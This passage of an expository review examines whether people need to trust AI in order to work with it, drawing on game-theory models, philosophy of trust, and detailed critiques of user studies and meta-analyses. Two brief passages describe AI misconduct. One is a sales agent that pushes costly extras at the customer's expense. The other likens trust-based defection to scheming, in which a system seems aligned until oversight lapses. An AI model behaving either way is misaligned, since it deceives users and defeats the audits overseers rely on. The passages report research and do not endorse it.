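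Han and colleagues also use "trust" for checking a partner less often, and they asked when this benefits a player. The usual account of tit-for-tat leaves out that a player has to find out her partner's last move before she can copy it. In their model, each check reduces her payoff. Their main example uses the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, with 0.25 deducted for each check, and a game lasts 50 rounds on average. Players choose among five strategies.

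| Strategy | What the player does | When she checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber defections by three, then keeps cooperating | Every round at first, then with a 25% chance per round |
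| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until the same point, then defects | Every round at first, then never |

If a check reveals that the partner has defected, the trust-based cooperator goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

In a game of 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each gain 50 from cooperating, but checking every round reduces this by 12.5, to 37.5. Two trust-based cooperators each check in only the first three rounds and about 12 of the other 47, which reduces their 50 by about 3.7, to 46.3.

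Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try a new one. They measured how much of the time the whole population used each strategy. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3, although tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free. When checks were expensive, the population spent most of its time always defecting. Even then, adding the two trust-based strategies raised overall cooperation.

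Players who trusted too much lost more to defectors. Against a trust-based defector, a player who checks with a 25% chance per round loses 1 point per round for about four rounds before she finds out. If she checks with a 4% chance, she keeps losing for about 21 rounds of a 50-round game, and the defector gains about 43 points. Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperation did best at a moderate level of checking, except when checking didn't reduce a player's payoff at all. When checking reduced payoffs very little and players were very trusting, the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation, because defectors could exploit too many players.

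In games of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation did best when the stakes were moderate. With tiny stakes, checking was not worthwhile, and players who always defected did best. Trust-based defection took over when the stakes were enormous, because a single betrayal gained more than the remaining rounds could offset. Longer games made trust-based cooperation more common and let it survive higher stakes.

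In both the model and the checking-cost example, trust reduces the need for checks. The AI in the example makes the same share of errors whether or not anyone looks, but a partner in the game can wait to defect until the other player stops looking. Han and colleagues think some AI products resemble this partner, because an AI agent may serve its designer's goals at the user's expense. In their example, a shop's virtual sales agent cooperates by recommending what the customer wants and defects by pushing expensive extras. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it and defects by asking for a human adviser. Han and colleagues expect people to use trust-based strategies more with such agents than with each other, because an agent's behaviour is harder to verify. This prediction comes from a simulation in which no human or AI took part.

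*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games. In a stag hunt, for example, a player does best by cooperating if she expects her partner to cooperate, and the only danger is that the partner won't. Trust-based cooperation was still common in this game, but it did not raise the level of cooperation. Once most players cooperate, those who always cooperate earn more because they never pay to check their partners. Where neither side gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, players could cooperate with little checking and without first building up a record.

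The result changed when players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. One such mistake can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for many rounds. A trust-based cooperator who doesn't check in that round never notices the mistake and keeps cooperating. When mistakes were possible, the trust-based strategies raised cooperation in all the games the researchers studied, including the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, they helped most when 2% to 3% of moves were mistakes. This benefit depends on missed mistakes doing little harm, so it would be small for an accountant whose client pays for every wrong figure.

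Perret and colleagues also connect trust-based defection with scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once they stop watching closely. The cost of a check is then the cost of auditing the system. A trust-based defector makes the same moves as an honest partner until the trust threshold, so only checks after that point can distinguish them.

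## The view that people rely on AI but do not trust it

Some philosophers would say that when the accountant checks 60 invoices and leaves the other 540 to an AI, she relies on it as she relies on her chair to hold her weight, but does not trust it. If they are right, everyone who works with AI does so without trusting it, and no survey or experiment is needed to show this.

### Betrayal and disappointment

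The modern debate began in 1986 with Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier argued that trusting someone differs from merely relying on them because it means relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time, but not on his good will. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

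Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". Her example is customers who keep buying food from a local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves. They may have no choice, so they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

Even so, Baier thought it "fairly obvious" that cooperative activity requires trust. She wrote that people who work under coercion must at least trust the overseer with the whip to do his part. This fits her own definition of trust poorly, because workers can count on an overseer to punish shirkers without believing that he wishes anyone well.

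Later philosophers kept the contrast between trust and reliance but often replaced good will with something else. For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* illustrates her view with the example of a chair that gives way without betraying the person sitting on it. It also distinguishes distrusting something from simply not relying on it, as when people don't rely on a table to tell the time but aren't suspicious of it either. In the same way, a person could use an AI without trusting or distrusting it.

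### Ryan's argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applied the distinction to AI when objecting to a European Commission expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". In his analysis, a person who trusts someone is confident that they will do something, believes they are competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. These three conditions can hold for AI. Passengers can be confident that a self-driving car will get them home, believe that it drives well, and come to harm if it doesn't.

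Ryan adds that the trusted party must be able to betray the person and must have the right kind of motive. Philosophers disagree about what that motive is, and he considers three accounts:

- On the affective account, the trusted party acts out of good will and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet this condition, because it feels nothing and so nothing matters to it.
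- On the normative account, the trusted party does what it ought to do and deserves blame if it fails. Ryan thinks that when a fault in a self-driving car causes a crash, the blame belongs to the manufacturer and not to the software.
- On the rational account, motive does not matter, and trusting means predicting that the other party will do as one hopes. AI meets this condition, but Ryan says that prediction is only reliance.

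To support the last point, he uses the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to treat them well without trusting him. Cook, Hardin and Levi hold that trust can rest on incentives alone. By the same reasoning, what they call trust would often be only reliance.

Ryan's affective account concerns what the AI feels, whereas psychologists use "affective trust" to describe what the user feels. For example, a lonely person can feel close to a chatbot that feels nothing. Ryan also limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks. Today's chatbots handle a much wider range of tasks, but that does not answer his objection, which is about feeling and responsibility, not skill.

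It is less clear whether trust requires the other party to have good will or only requires the person who trusts to believe they do. Someone who hands her savings to a swindler trusts him, though he has no good will towards her. Likewise, a user who wrongly believes that a chatbot cares about her may still trust it. Ryan calls such trust in AI "misplaced trust", which suggests that people can have it. His argument therefore better supports the conclusion that people should not trust AI than the conclusion that they do not.

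### Trust that an AI will keep to a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that a person trusts an AI if she believes it can keep to a contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract is whatever she expects of the AI, whether or not anyone has stated it. For example, a loan officer might expect a credit-scoring model to be accurate, or not to discriminate by race. Trust in this sense does not require good will. Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no intentions, but they avoid the word "reliance" because people tend to treat AI as if it had them.

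Because trust is tied to a particular contract, a person can trust a tool in one respect and distrust it in another. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. The accountant may likewise trust her chatbot to write clearly but distrust it with figures. She uses its draft anyway, so by this definition people can collaborate with an AI that they distrust in some respect. Researchers who use a questionnaire to ask her only whether she trusts "the AI" cannot tell which contract she has in mind.

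Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it comes from the AI's actual ability to keep to the contract. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the AI happens to be accurate. To tell the two apart, they suggest measuring people's trust, making the AI better or worse, and measuring again. If trust stays the same, it did not depend on how well the AI worked.

They also argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, because nothing bad can happen to them. By this standard, many questionnaire studies, including Georganta and Ulfert's experiment with an imaginary teammate, measure something weaker than trust.

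### Trust in objects and trust in their makers

Other philosophers reject the idea that objects can only disappoint. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, points out that climbers talk of trusting a rope, and that people who have lived through earthquakes say they no longer trust the ground. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while being generally disposed not to question it. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step, but she does not trust it because she keeps testing it. If it gives way, she is glum, whereas someone who had not been thinking about the ground feels shocked and betrayed.

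Nguyen presents this as one form of trust, alongside trust in people. On this account, people can trust AI, but they can also work with AI they don't trust. An accountant who checks every figure from an AI is using it without trusting it, like the walker in the muddy field. By this definition, though, checking is a sign that trust is missing, much as it is in Loi and colleagues' account.

Another reply is that people who trust an AI really trust whoever made it. Nguyen attributes a similar view to Sanford Goldberg, who thinks a person who feels betrayed by her phone is holding its manufacturer to account. Ryan accepts that people can trust companies. In his example, eBay's users trust the company to protect them from fraud but only rely on its website and algorithms. Jacovi and colleagues likewise treat trust based on an AI's developer as trust between people "by proxy", and exclude it from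 their definition of trust in AI.

Nguyen has two objections to explaining all trust in objects as trust in their makers. First, the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how these systems work inside. Second, a climber with an old rope wants to know what the rope has been through, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Similarly, a well-meaning AI company's chatbot may still get a client's tax wrong.

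The evidence is harder to interpret because people can trust a company but not its product, or the reverse. Some participants in Schreibelmayr and colleagues' study, for example, may have been thinking of banks when they rated their trust in the banking assistant.

### Whether chatbots change the answer

People may treat a chatbot as a person, which they would not do with a rope. The security specialist Bruce Schneier warns in *AI and Trust* that people will mistake AI services for friends, and that the corporations controlling these services will take advantage of this. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, compare chatbots to skilled salespeople whose goals come from the organisation that deploys them. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that fluent language, apparent empathy and quick replies lead people to trust chatbots that have not proved reliable. They therefore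 distinguish the trust people feel from the trustworthiness that regulators want. A company that disclosed its chatbot's error rate, for example, would be doing what regulators ask, but its users might trust the chatbot less.

If trust can arise this way, people may not need to believe that a chatbot has good will. *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026) attributes to Mark Coeckelbergh the view that people trust whatever appears trustworthy and plays the social game well, and that chatbots can do both. Donati (2025) argues against both dismissing all trust in autonomous systems as misplaced and applying theories of "genuine" trust to them. She holds that dealing with these systems is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object.

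Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, agrees that people often trust generative AI as they would trust a person, but thinks this is a mistake. In his view, an informant deserves this kind of trust only if they present what they believe to be true. He borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she did not believe what she taught. He argues that generative AI does not believe or disbelieve anything, because it imitates human reasoning without understanding what it says. His argument depends heavily on this claim about understanding, which he acknowledges some researchers dispute.

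Pritchard's other argument does not depend on it. He says that even to deserve the kind of trust people place in objects, a thing must be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail. A parachute may open 99% of the time and still come close to failing on every jump. Pritchard thinks AI is similar, because its answers are usually right but it can easily invent a fact or a source. He concludes that someone who believes a claim only because an AI produced it does not know the claim is true. This argument is stronger for some uses than for others, because how easily an AI goes wrong varies with the task.

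Pritchard argues that people can still gain knowledge from AI if they check its answers instead of merely trusting it. He describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work, so a client has good reason to rely on him without trusting him. The accountant who compares a chatbot's figures with her ledger is in much the same position, except that she does the auditing herself.

### How definitions decide the question

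*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma in this debate. If trust consists only of what people believe or know about an AI, it is hard to say how trustworthy AI differs from reliable AI. If trust requires good will, calling an AI trustworthy is a category mistake. Whether people need trust to collaborate with AI depends just as much on how trust is defined.

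| What "trust" means | Can people collaborate with AI without trust? | Would studies of users help? |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a moral agent, who could betray one | Yes, always, if AI is not a moral agent | No |
| Being willing to rely | No, because anyone who willingly relies on an AI trusts it | No |
| An attitude that researchers measure separately from behaviour | Possibly | Yes |

If trust requires a moral agent, people work with AI without trusting it, just as they do with hammers. This does not help an employer who wants to know whether staff with a low opinion of an AI will use it. But Ryan accepts that people can have more or less confidence in an AI, so the employer can still ask whether staff need confidence in it to rely on it, which is the same question without the word "trust".

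If trust is instead defined as willingness to rely, an accountant who chooses to use an AI trusts it by definition, because she is willing to rely on it to some extent. This is true even if she expects dozens of mistakes and checks every invoice. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable is narrower, because someone who checks everything is hardly vulnerable.

A similar problem arises when researchers infer trust from behaviour. Raees and Papangelis describe "demonstrated trust", a measure based on what people do, such as whether they agree with an AI's advice. If following advice counts as trust, no participant can follow advice without trusting it. Yet Raees and Papangelis also note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Researchers can find such people only by measuring trust another way.

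Researchers can test whether collaboration needs trust only if they treat trust as an attitude, as Lee and See do, and measure it separately from behavior. The evidence from surveys, experiments and economic games bears on trust in this sense. It does not settle whether AI deserves trust, or whether Baier would have called this attitude trust.

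## The 2023 study that found willingness to collaborate at low trust

Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust*, asked 100 people whether they would collaborate with an AI model and how much they trusted it to make rational decisions. The answers correlated at only 0.3, and on average, participants were most willing to collaborate with the model they trusted least. The researchers, at Koç University in Türkiye, took this to suggest that collaboration may not require cognitive trust. The study challenges the precondition view more directly than the acceptance surveys do, because one group of participants combined fairly low trust with high willingness, though that group had only six members.

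Kural and colleagues wanted to predict, before a model's release, whether people would work with it and trust it. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to predict this from features of the model, such as its accuracy, or of the user, such as age. The 2023 study instead compared how a person and a model judged the same cases.

### The task and the two questions

Participants had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If two dogs are running through a field, it follows that there are animals outdoors (entailment). It might be true that some puppies are chasing a stick (neutral), and it cannot be true that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

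The sentence pairs came from a public dataset in which five people labelled each pair. Kural and colleagues used pairs where four of the five agreed, because unanimous ones were too easy. They cut 90 such pairs to 50 to suit people's attention spans, mainly by dropping pairs that two or more models labelled the same way with over 95% confidence. They also added seven pairs that the models got right and the combined human answer got wrong.

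Five models took part, and newer ones have long since overtaken them all:

- RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which the researchers trained further on this task.
- An "enhanced LSTM" from 2016, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence word by word.
- OpenAI's text-davinci-003 ("Davinci"), a relative of GPT-3, which answered without any training on the task.
- A simple classifier that looked only at which words appear in the two sentences.
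- A baseline that assigned its percentages at random.

On the final 50 pairs, RoBERTa and the LSTM were each right 72% of the time, and Davinci was right 42% of the time. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

Kural and colleagues recruited 159 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and kept 100, all college-educated. They removed anyone who got fewer than 60% of the pairs right, so the remaining participants were all reasonably good at the task. The median participant took 35 minutes, and the average payment was £4.

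After some training and a ten-question quiz, participants worked through the 50 pairs. For each pair, they saw five sets of percentages, one from each model, such as 55% contradiction, 35% neutral and 10% entailment, and chose the set closest to their own view. Kural and colleagues treated the chosen set as the participant's own answer and measured its distance from each model's answer. They then matched each participant with the model that had the smallest total distance over all the pairs. Sixty people matched RoBERTa, 34 the LSTM and six Davinci. Nobody matched the word-based classifier or the random baseline.

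Participants then looked through their agreements and disagreements with the matched model, including pairs that only the model got right and pairs that only they got right. They answered the two questions only after this review. "Would you collaborate with this agent to accomplish the task?" had five possible answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". For "how much do you trust the agent to make rational decisions?" they chose a number from 1 to 5. Their trust ratings therefore had a better basis than those in Schreibelmayr and colleagues' study, whose participants had only watched a short video.

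### Three measures of disagreement

Each answer in the study is a probability distribution, with percentages for the three labels that add up to 100%. Two people can both favour entailment but differ in how certain they are. Kural and colleagues used three measures that capture such differences. In the formulas below, *P* is the participant's distribution, *Q* is the model's, and Σ is the sum over the three labels.

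- Forward KL = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)
- Inverse KL = Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*)
- Jensen-Shannon distance = √(½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information is lost when one distribution is used in place of another. Forward KL weights each label by the participant's percentage, so it becomes large when the model gives almost 0% to a label that the participant gave a substantial percentage. Inverse KL weights each label by the model's percentage, so it becomes large in the opposite case. KL becomes infinite if one side gives 0% to a label that the other gives more than 0%. Kural and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance for the matching, which is always finite and is the same in both directions.

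Suppose a participant gives 50% to entailment, 40% to neutral and 10% to contradiction, while the model gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Forward KL is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or −0.29 + 0.83 + 0.07 = 0.61. The neutral label contributes the most because the participant gives it 40% and the model only 5%. Inverse KL is 0.39. If the participant and the model swapped distributions, forward KL would be 0.39 and inverse KL would be 0.61.

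| Participant (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Model | Forward KL | Inverse KL | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 90%, 5% | 2.46 | 2.46 | 0.68 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kural and colleagues think low inverse KL goes with willingness to collaborate, because it means the person and the model confidently agree on an answer, whether or not it is right. They think trust also requires low forward KL, which means the model is not overconfident where the person has doubts. Because the Jensen-Shannon distance reflects both, they suggest it as an indicator of trust.

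As the last row of the example shows, two parties who are equally unsure also have an inverse KL of zero, so a low value alone doesn't show shared confidence. The paper does have separate evidence of it. Davinci gave its top label an average probability of 94%, and the six people who matched it chose answers with an average confidence of 91%. Both figures were lower for RoBERTa (80% and 86%) and the LSTM (83% and 84%).

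The participants' confidence came from the models, since they could only pick from the percentages on the screen. When several models gave the same label, about two-thirds of participants chose the most confident version almost every time. Some may have been that sure, while others may have liked a firm answer or become surer because they saw one. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomized experiment that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's. An apparent similarity between a person and a model may therefore be partly caused by the model.

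### Ratings by model

Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to collaborate averaged 3.88 and cognitive trust averaged 3.34. The averages for each model were as follows.

| Matched model | People | Forward KL | Inverse KL | Jensen-Shannon distance | Willingness to collaborate | Cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60 | 0.53 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 3.9 | 3.36 |
| LSTM | 34 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 3.7 | 3.41 |
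| Davinci | 6 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 4.1 | 2.66 |

Davinci fits the researchers' account. It had the lowest inverse KL, and people were most willing to collaborate with it. It also had the highest forward KL, and people trusted it least. The researchers suggest that people lost trust when they saw Davinci being very sure of wrong answers.

The other two models fit less well. RoBERTa had slightly higher inverse KL than the LSTM, yet people were more willing to collaborate with it. Only the Jensen-Shannon distance ranks all three models exactly as trust does. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to trust would match one time in six. Kural and colleagues also tried several other measures, such as the percentage of matching labels, and left them out because of "unpromising results". Trying more measures makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. Kural and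 colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare more models before drawing a firm conclusion.

Davinci's low inverse KL also has a simpler source than shared confidence. Its participants picked the model's exact percentages more often, and each exact pick made the divergence for that pair zero. The six participants who matched Davinci did this on 53% of the pairs, compared with 25% for those who matched RoBERTa and 39% for the LSTM. If the published figures are averages over all 50 pairs, inverse KL on the remaining pairs was roughly 2.1 for Davinci, 1.6 for RoBERTa and 2.0 for the LSTM, so on those pairs Davinci's participants were at least as far from their model as the others were from theirs.

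The paper's main claim about similarity is that people tend to collaborate with the models most similar to them. The study cannot show this, because each person rated only the model most similar to them. Their average willingness to collaborate was 3.88, but it might have been just as high for a model chosen at random. The group averages even suggest the opposite, since willingness was lowest for the LSTM, which people were closest to on average, and highest for Davinci, which they were furthest from.

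### Six people

The finding that people will collaborate with a model they hardly trust depends on the six participants in the Davinci group. Their ratings averaged 2.66 for trust and 4.1 for collaboration, so they must total 16 and 25 if the paper truncated the averages instead of rounding them. If two of the six had rated their willingness to collaborate one point lower, such as "probably yes" instead of "definitely yes", the average would have been 3.83, below RoBERTa's. The difference in trust is more robust, because the Davinci group's ratings would have had to total five points more to overtake RoBERTa's.

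These averages do not prove that any one person combined low trust with high willingness. Both sets of invented ratings below have the same averages, and each column represents one person.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: trust | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Set 1: collaboration | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.17 |
| Set 2: trust | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 |
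| Set 2: collaboration | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.17 |

In the first set, the only person with little trust answered "definitely not", and everyone who would collaborate gave a trust rating of 3. In the second, A and B have little trust in Davinci but would still collaborate with it. The second set looks more natural, but the first is also consistent with the published averages.

It is also odd that these six people were so willing to collaborate, because Davinci could rarely have corrected them. On average, they got 33 of the 50 pairs right and Davinci got 21. They and Davinci gave different labels on 18 pairs. To finish 12 ahead, the participants must have been right on at least 12 of those 18, and Davinci on at most three. Following Davinci would therefore have corrected at most three of their answers and made 12 to 15 of them wrong. By the same reasoning, RoBERTa and the LSTM could each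 have corrected up to eight of their participants' answers.

Unlike the accountant, the six participants had no ledger to check Davinci against, and they had just looked through its mistakes. They may have enjoyed working with a confident agent that often agreed with them, or they may not have thought about what they would gain. Kural and colleagues explain the participants' willingness to collaborate by saying that people like to share a confident answer even when it is wrong. If that is right, their willingness is a bad guide to whether the collaboration would go well.

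### What the participants were rating

Participants in this study judged the sentence pairs themselves, saw a model's answers, and said whether they would collaborate with it, but none of them actually did. The question did not explain what collaborating would involve. One person might have pictured asking the model for a second opinion, and another giving it half of the sentence pairs. These require very different amounts of trust, but both people could answer "probably yes".

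*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recorded such choices directly, in a question-answering game that people were trying to win with AI agents. It counted 387 decisions about whether to let an agent answer, made before people saw its output, and 1,440 about whether to adopt its suggestion. In Kural and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants could agree to collaborate without having to do it, and a wrong answer about dogs in a field would not have hurt anyone. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, a trust rating given under these conditions measures something weaker than trust.

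Trust was also moderate rather than very low. The overall average, 3.34, was above the midpoint of the scale, and most participants chose 3 or 4. Even Davinci's 2.66 was closer to the midpoint than to 2. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about people with moderate trust, but very little about people with none.

The two overall averages don't show that people are more willing to collaborate with AI than to trust it, even though Kural and colleagues call the collaboration score "considerably higher", because the two scales have different units. The middle answer on the collaboration scale is "neutral", between no and yes, while a 3 on the trust scale means a moderate amount of trust. Someone who trusts a model moderately and would therefore probably work with it scores 3 on trust and 4 on collaboration, which is consistent with the view that trust comes first. If the trust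 question had been "Do you trust this agent?", with "probably not" and "probably yes" among the answers, the gap might have been smaller or have disappeared.

The trust question was also narrow. It covered rational decisions, which is a fair measure of cognitive trust, but the study didn't measure affective trust. A participant who felt some kinship with a model that thought as she did could have felt affective trust in it while doubting its judgement. Her case would show at most that people can collaborate with AI without cognitive trust.

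Matching people with similar models removed many of the ratings that would have best tested the precondition view. Forward KL between Davinci and participants averaged 0.81 for the six who rated it and 2.76 for all 100. For most people, Davinci's answers had the kind of overconfidence that Kural and colleagues think damages trust, but those people never rated it. No one rated the random baseline either. If participants had rated all five models, many would probably have given the bad ones low scores on both questions, which would have strengthened the correlation. They might also have said they would work with models they did not trust at all, which would have been much better evidence against the precondition view than six people's ratings of Davinci.

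### The correlation and the two missing people

Across individuals, Kural and colleagues found a correlation of 0.3 between the trust and willingness ratings (*p* = 0.002). If the two had no straight-line relationship, only about two in a thousand samples of this size would show a correlation at least this strong. People who trusted their model more tended to be somewhat more willing to collaborate with it, although with so few people the true correlation could be a good deal weaker or stronger.

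The correlation between trust and willingness across participants can be positive even though the models' ranking by trust is the exact reverse of their ranking by willingness. RoBERTa and the LSTM differ by only 0.05 in trust, so the reversal comes almost entirely from Davinci, whose six participants have little effect on a correlation across nearly 100 people. Among the 60 people who matched RoBERTa, those who trusted it more may well have been more willing to work with it. Davinci may have had some quality, such as confidence, that made people like working with it but doubt its judgement. Comparing the three models' averages cannot show how a person's willingness changes when their trust rises or falls.

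The researchers conclude from the correlation that cognitive trust "may not be a necessity for high collaboration rates". The "may" is appropriate, but "rates" suggests behaviour, and the study collected only ratings. They are similarly careful in the abstract, where they write that collaboration "does not necessarily imply a similar level of cognitive trust". In their conclusion they go further and describe people as "still likely to collaborate" with models in which they have low trust. They also warn that their findings are "bound to the small set of experimented models, task, dataset and user pool". Gebeşçe, Kural and colleagues (2025) presented a later version under the same title at a conference in Yokohama, and kept the abstract's careful wording and the sample of 100.

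The correlation covers 98 people because Kural and colleagues first removed two outliers. They do not say what made these two unusual or what rule they used. Removing outliers is a poor choice when the question is whether trust is necessary, because one genuine exception would show that it isn't, and an exception is likely to look like an outlier. Someone who gave trust a 1 and answered "definitely yes" to collaboration would be such an exception. Removing outliers is often sensible when describing a general trend, which a couple of careless answers can distort.

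Two people can also change the size of the correlation. Suppose the other 98 people's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 on both scales. If both missing people had rated their trust in their model at 1 but said they would definitely collaborate, they would be striking evidence against the precondition view, and including them would lower the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.2. If both had given the lowest answer to each question, they would fit that view well, and including them would raise the correlation to about 0.42.

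It would help most to know how many people rated their trust at 1 or 2 and answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes" to collaboration. Kural and colleagues give the averages, the correlation and a separate chart for each rating, but none of these shows how the same person answered both questions, so the count would have to come from individual answers. The research group's public dataset, GGLab's *cogeval*, has one folder of human data and one of machine data, and the paper lists participants' outputs among the material it shares. The count should restore the two excluded outliers and keep the 1s separate from the 2s, since a 2 still indicates a little trust.

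## How well trust ratings predict what people do

Participants in Kural and colleagues' study did not work with the model they rated, so the correlation of 0.3 is between two opinions. Other researchers have compared trust ratings with behavior, such as how often people switch a system on or follow its advice. Some found no relationship, and others found an almost perfect one. Much of this difference comes from whether the researchers compared individuals or averaged them into groups first.

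### Trust and reliance in older studies

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) averaged the correlations that earlier researchers had found between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it, and called the result "quite low". The individual correlations are in a chapter of Patton's earlier dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). For that chapter, she searched Google Scholar and the main human-factors journal and conference, and kept articles that measured trust by questionnaire and also recorded how often people used the automation or agreed with it. She left out articles that recorded only how accurate people were, since a person can be right without following the machine.

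Her table lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, ranging from -0.23 to 0.71 and averaging 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means the two share about 2% of their variance, so a participant's trust in the machine was typically a poor predictor of how much they used it.

The exact average correlation is uncertain. Patton calls 0.15 a weighted average, but it matches the simple average of the 25 correlations, and weighting them by sample size gives about 0.165. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Patton gives the average as 0.13 and 0.11. The correlation is weak whichever figure is right, because even 0.165 leaves 97% of the variance unexplained.

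The studies themselves are a bigger concern. Five of the correlations come from two experiments in the 1990s, which had six and 18 participants. The highest, 0.71, is from Muir and Moray's experiment with a simulated plant, and a later team failed to replicate the results. With six participants, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.2 to nearly 1. If larger samples are given more weight, a single article from 2020 accounts for about half of the total weight. The newest study in the table dates from 2022, so none tested the chatbots people use now.

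The average also combines different behaviours. In one 2022 study, participants who trusted the system more were slightly more likely to accept its all-clears (correlations of 0.13 to 0.20) but not its alarms (-0.22 to -0.03). Someone who mostly hears all-clears from a system may come to rely on it in a way that a single figure for "reliance" does not show.

Patton and Wickens separately analyzed experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and reliance, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. Trust and reliance can therefore rise together when a machine improves, even though differences in trust between users only weakly predict which of them uses it more.

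### Trust and checking

If trust mainly changes how closely people check an AI, it should predict checking better than it predicts reliance. Patton found some support for this in studies that tracked eye movements. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of -0.31. Trust and looking shared nearly 10% of their variance, about four times as much as trust and reliance.

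This average rests on only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from Muir and Moray's study of six people. Patton left out a fourth, from a study in which 45 participants could click to see more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's advice. In that study, trust and looking for more information were positively correlated, at 0.35. She excluded it because clicking and reading take more effort than a glance. Including it would have weakened the average to -0.14. But the accountant who compares a chatbot's figures with her ledger also puts in more effort than a glance, so the excluded study may be closer to her case than the others are.

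*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three further experiments. Participants who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often. Trust based on how the automation worked, or on what its designers meant it to do, showed no such relationship. Performance-based trust is the closest of the three types to cognitive trust.

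In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment in which checking took more effort. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a percentage for the AI's certainty, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation in ordinary language. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict before deciding whether to use it or do more research. After each decision they recorded what they had based it on, and at the end they rated their trust in the AI.

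| What participants did more or less often | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 0.425 |
| Based the decision on the AI's explanation | 0.26 |
| Based the decision on the documents | -0.29 |

People who trusted the AI more relied more on its verdicts and explanations and less on the documents. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These results support the link between trust and checking with a much better sample than the eye-movement studies had, although trust predicted following the AI more strongly than it predicted checking. Most participants looked at the documents whatever their level of trust. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

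Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI, but negative correlations within all three groups (-0.35, -0.17 and -0.35). Combining the groups could hardly produce a positive correlation, because they did not differ detectably in trust and followed the AI about equally often. The three negative figures average -0.29, which is the overall correlation between trust and using the documents, so they may be mislabelled results for document use.

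### Pilots and a flood barrier

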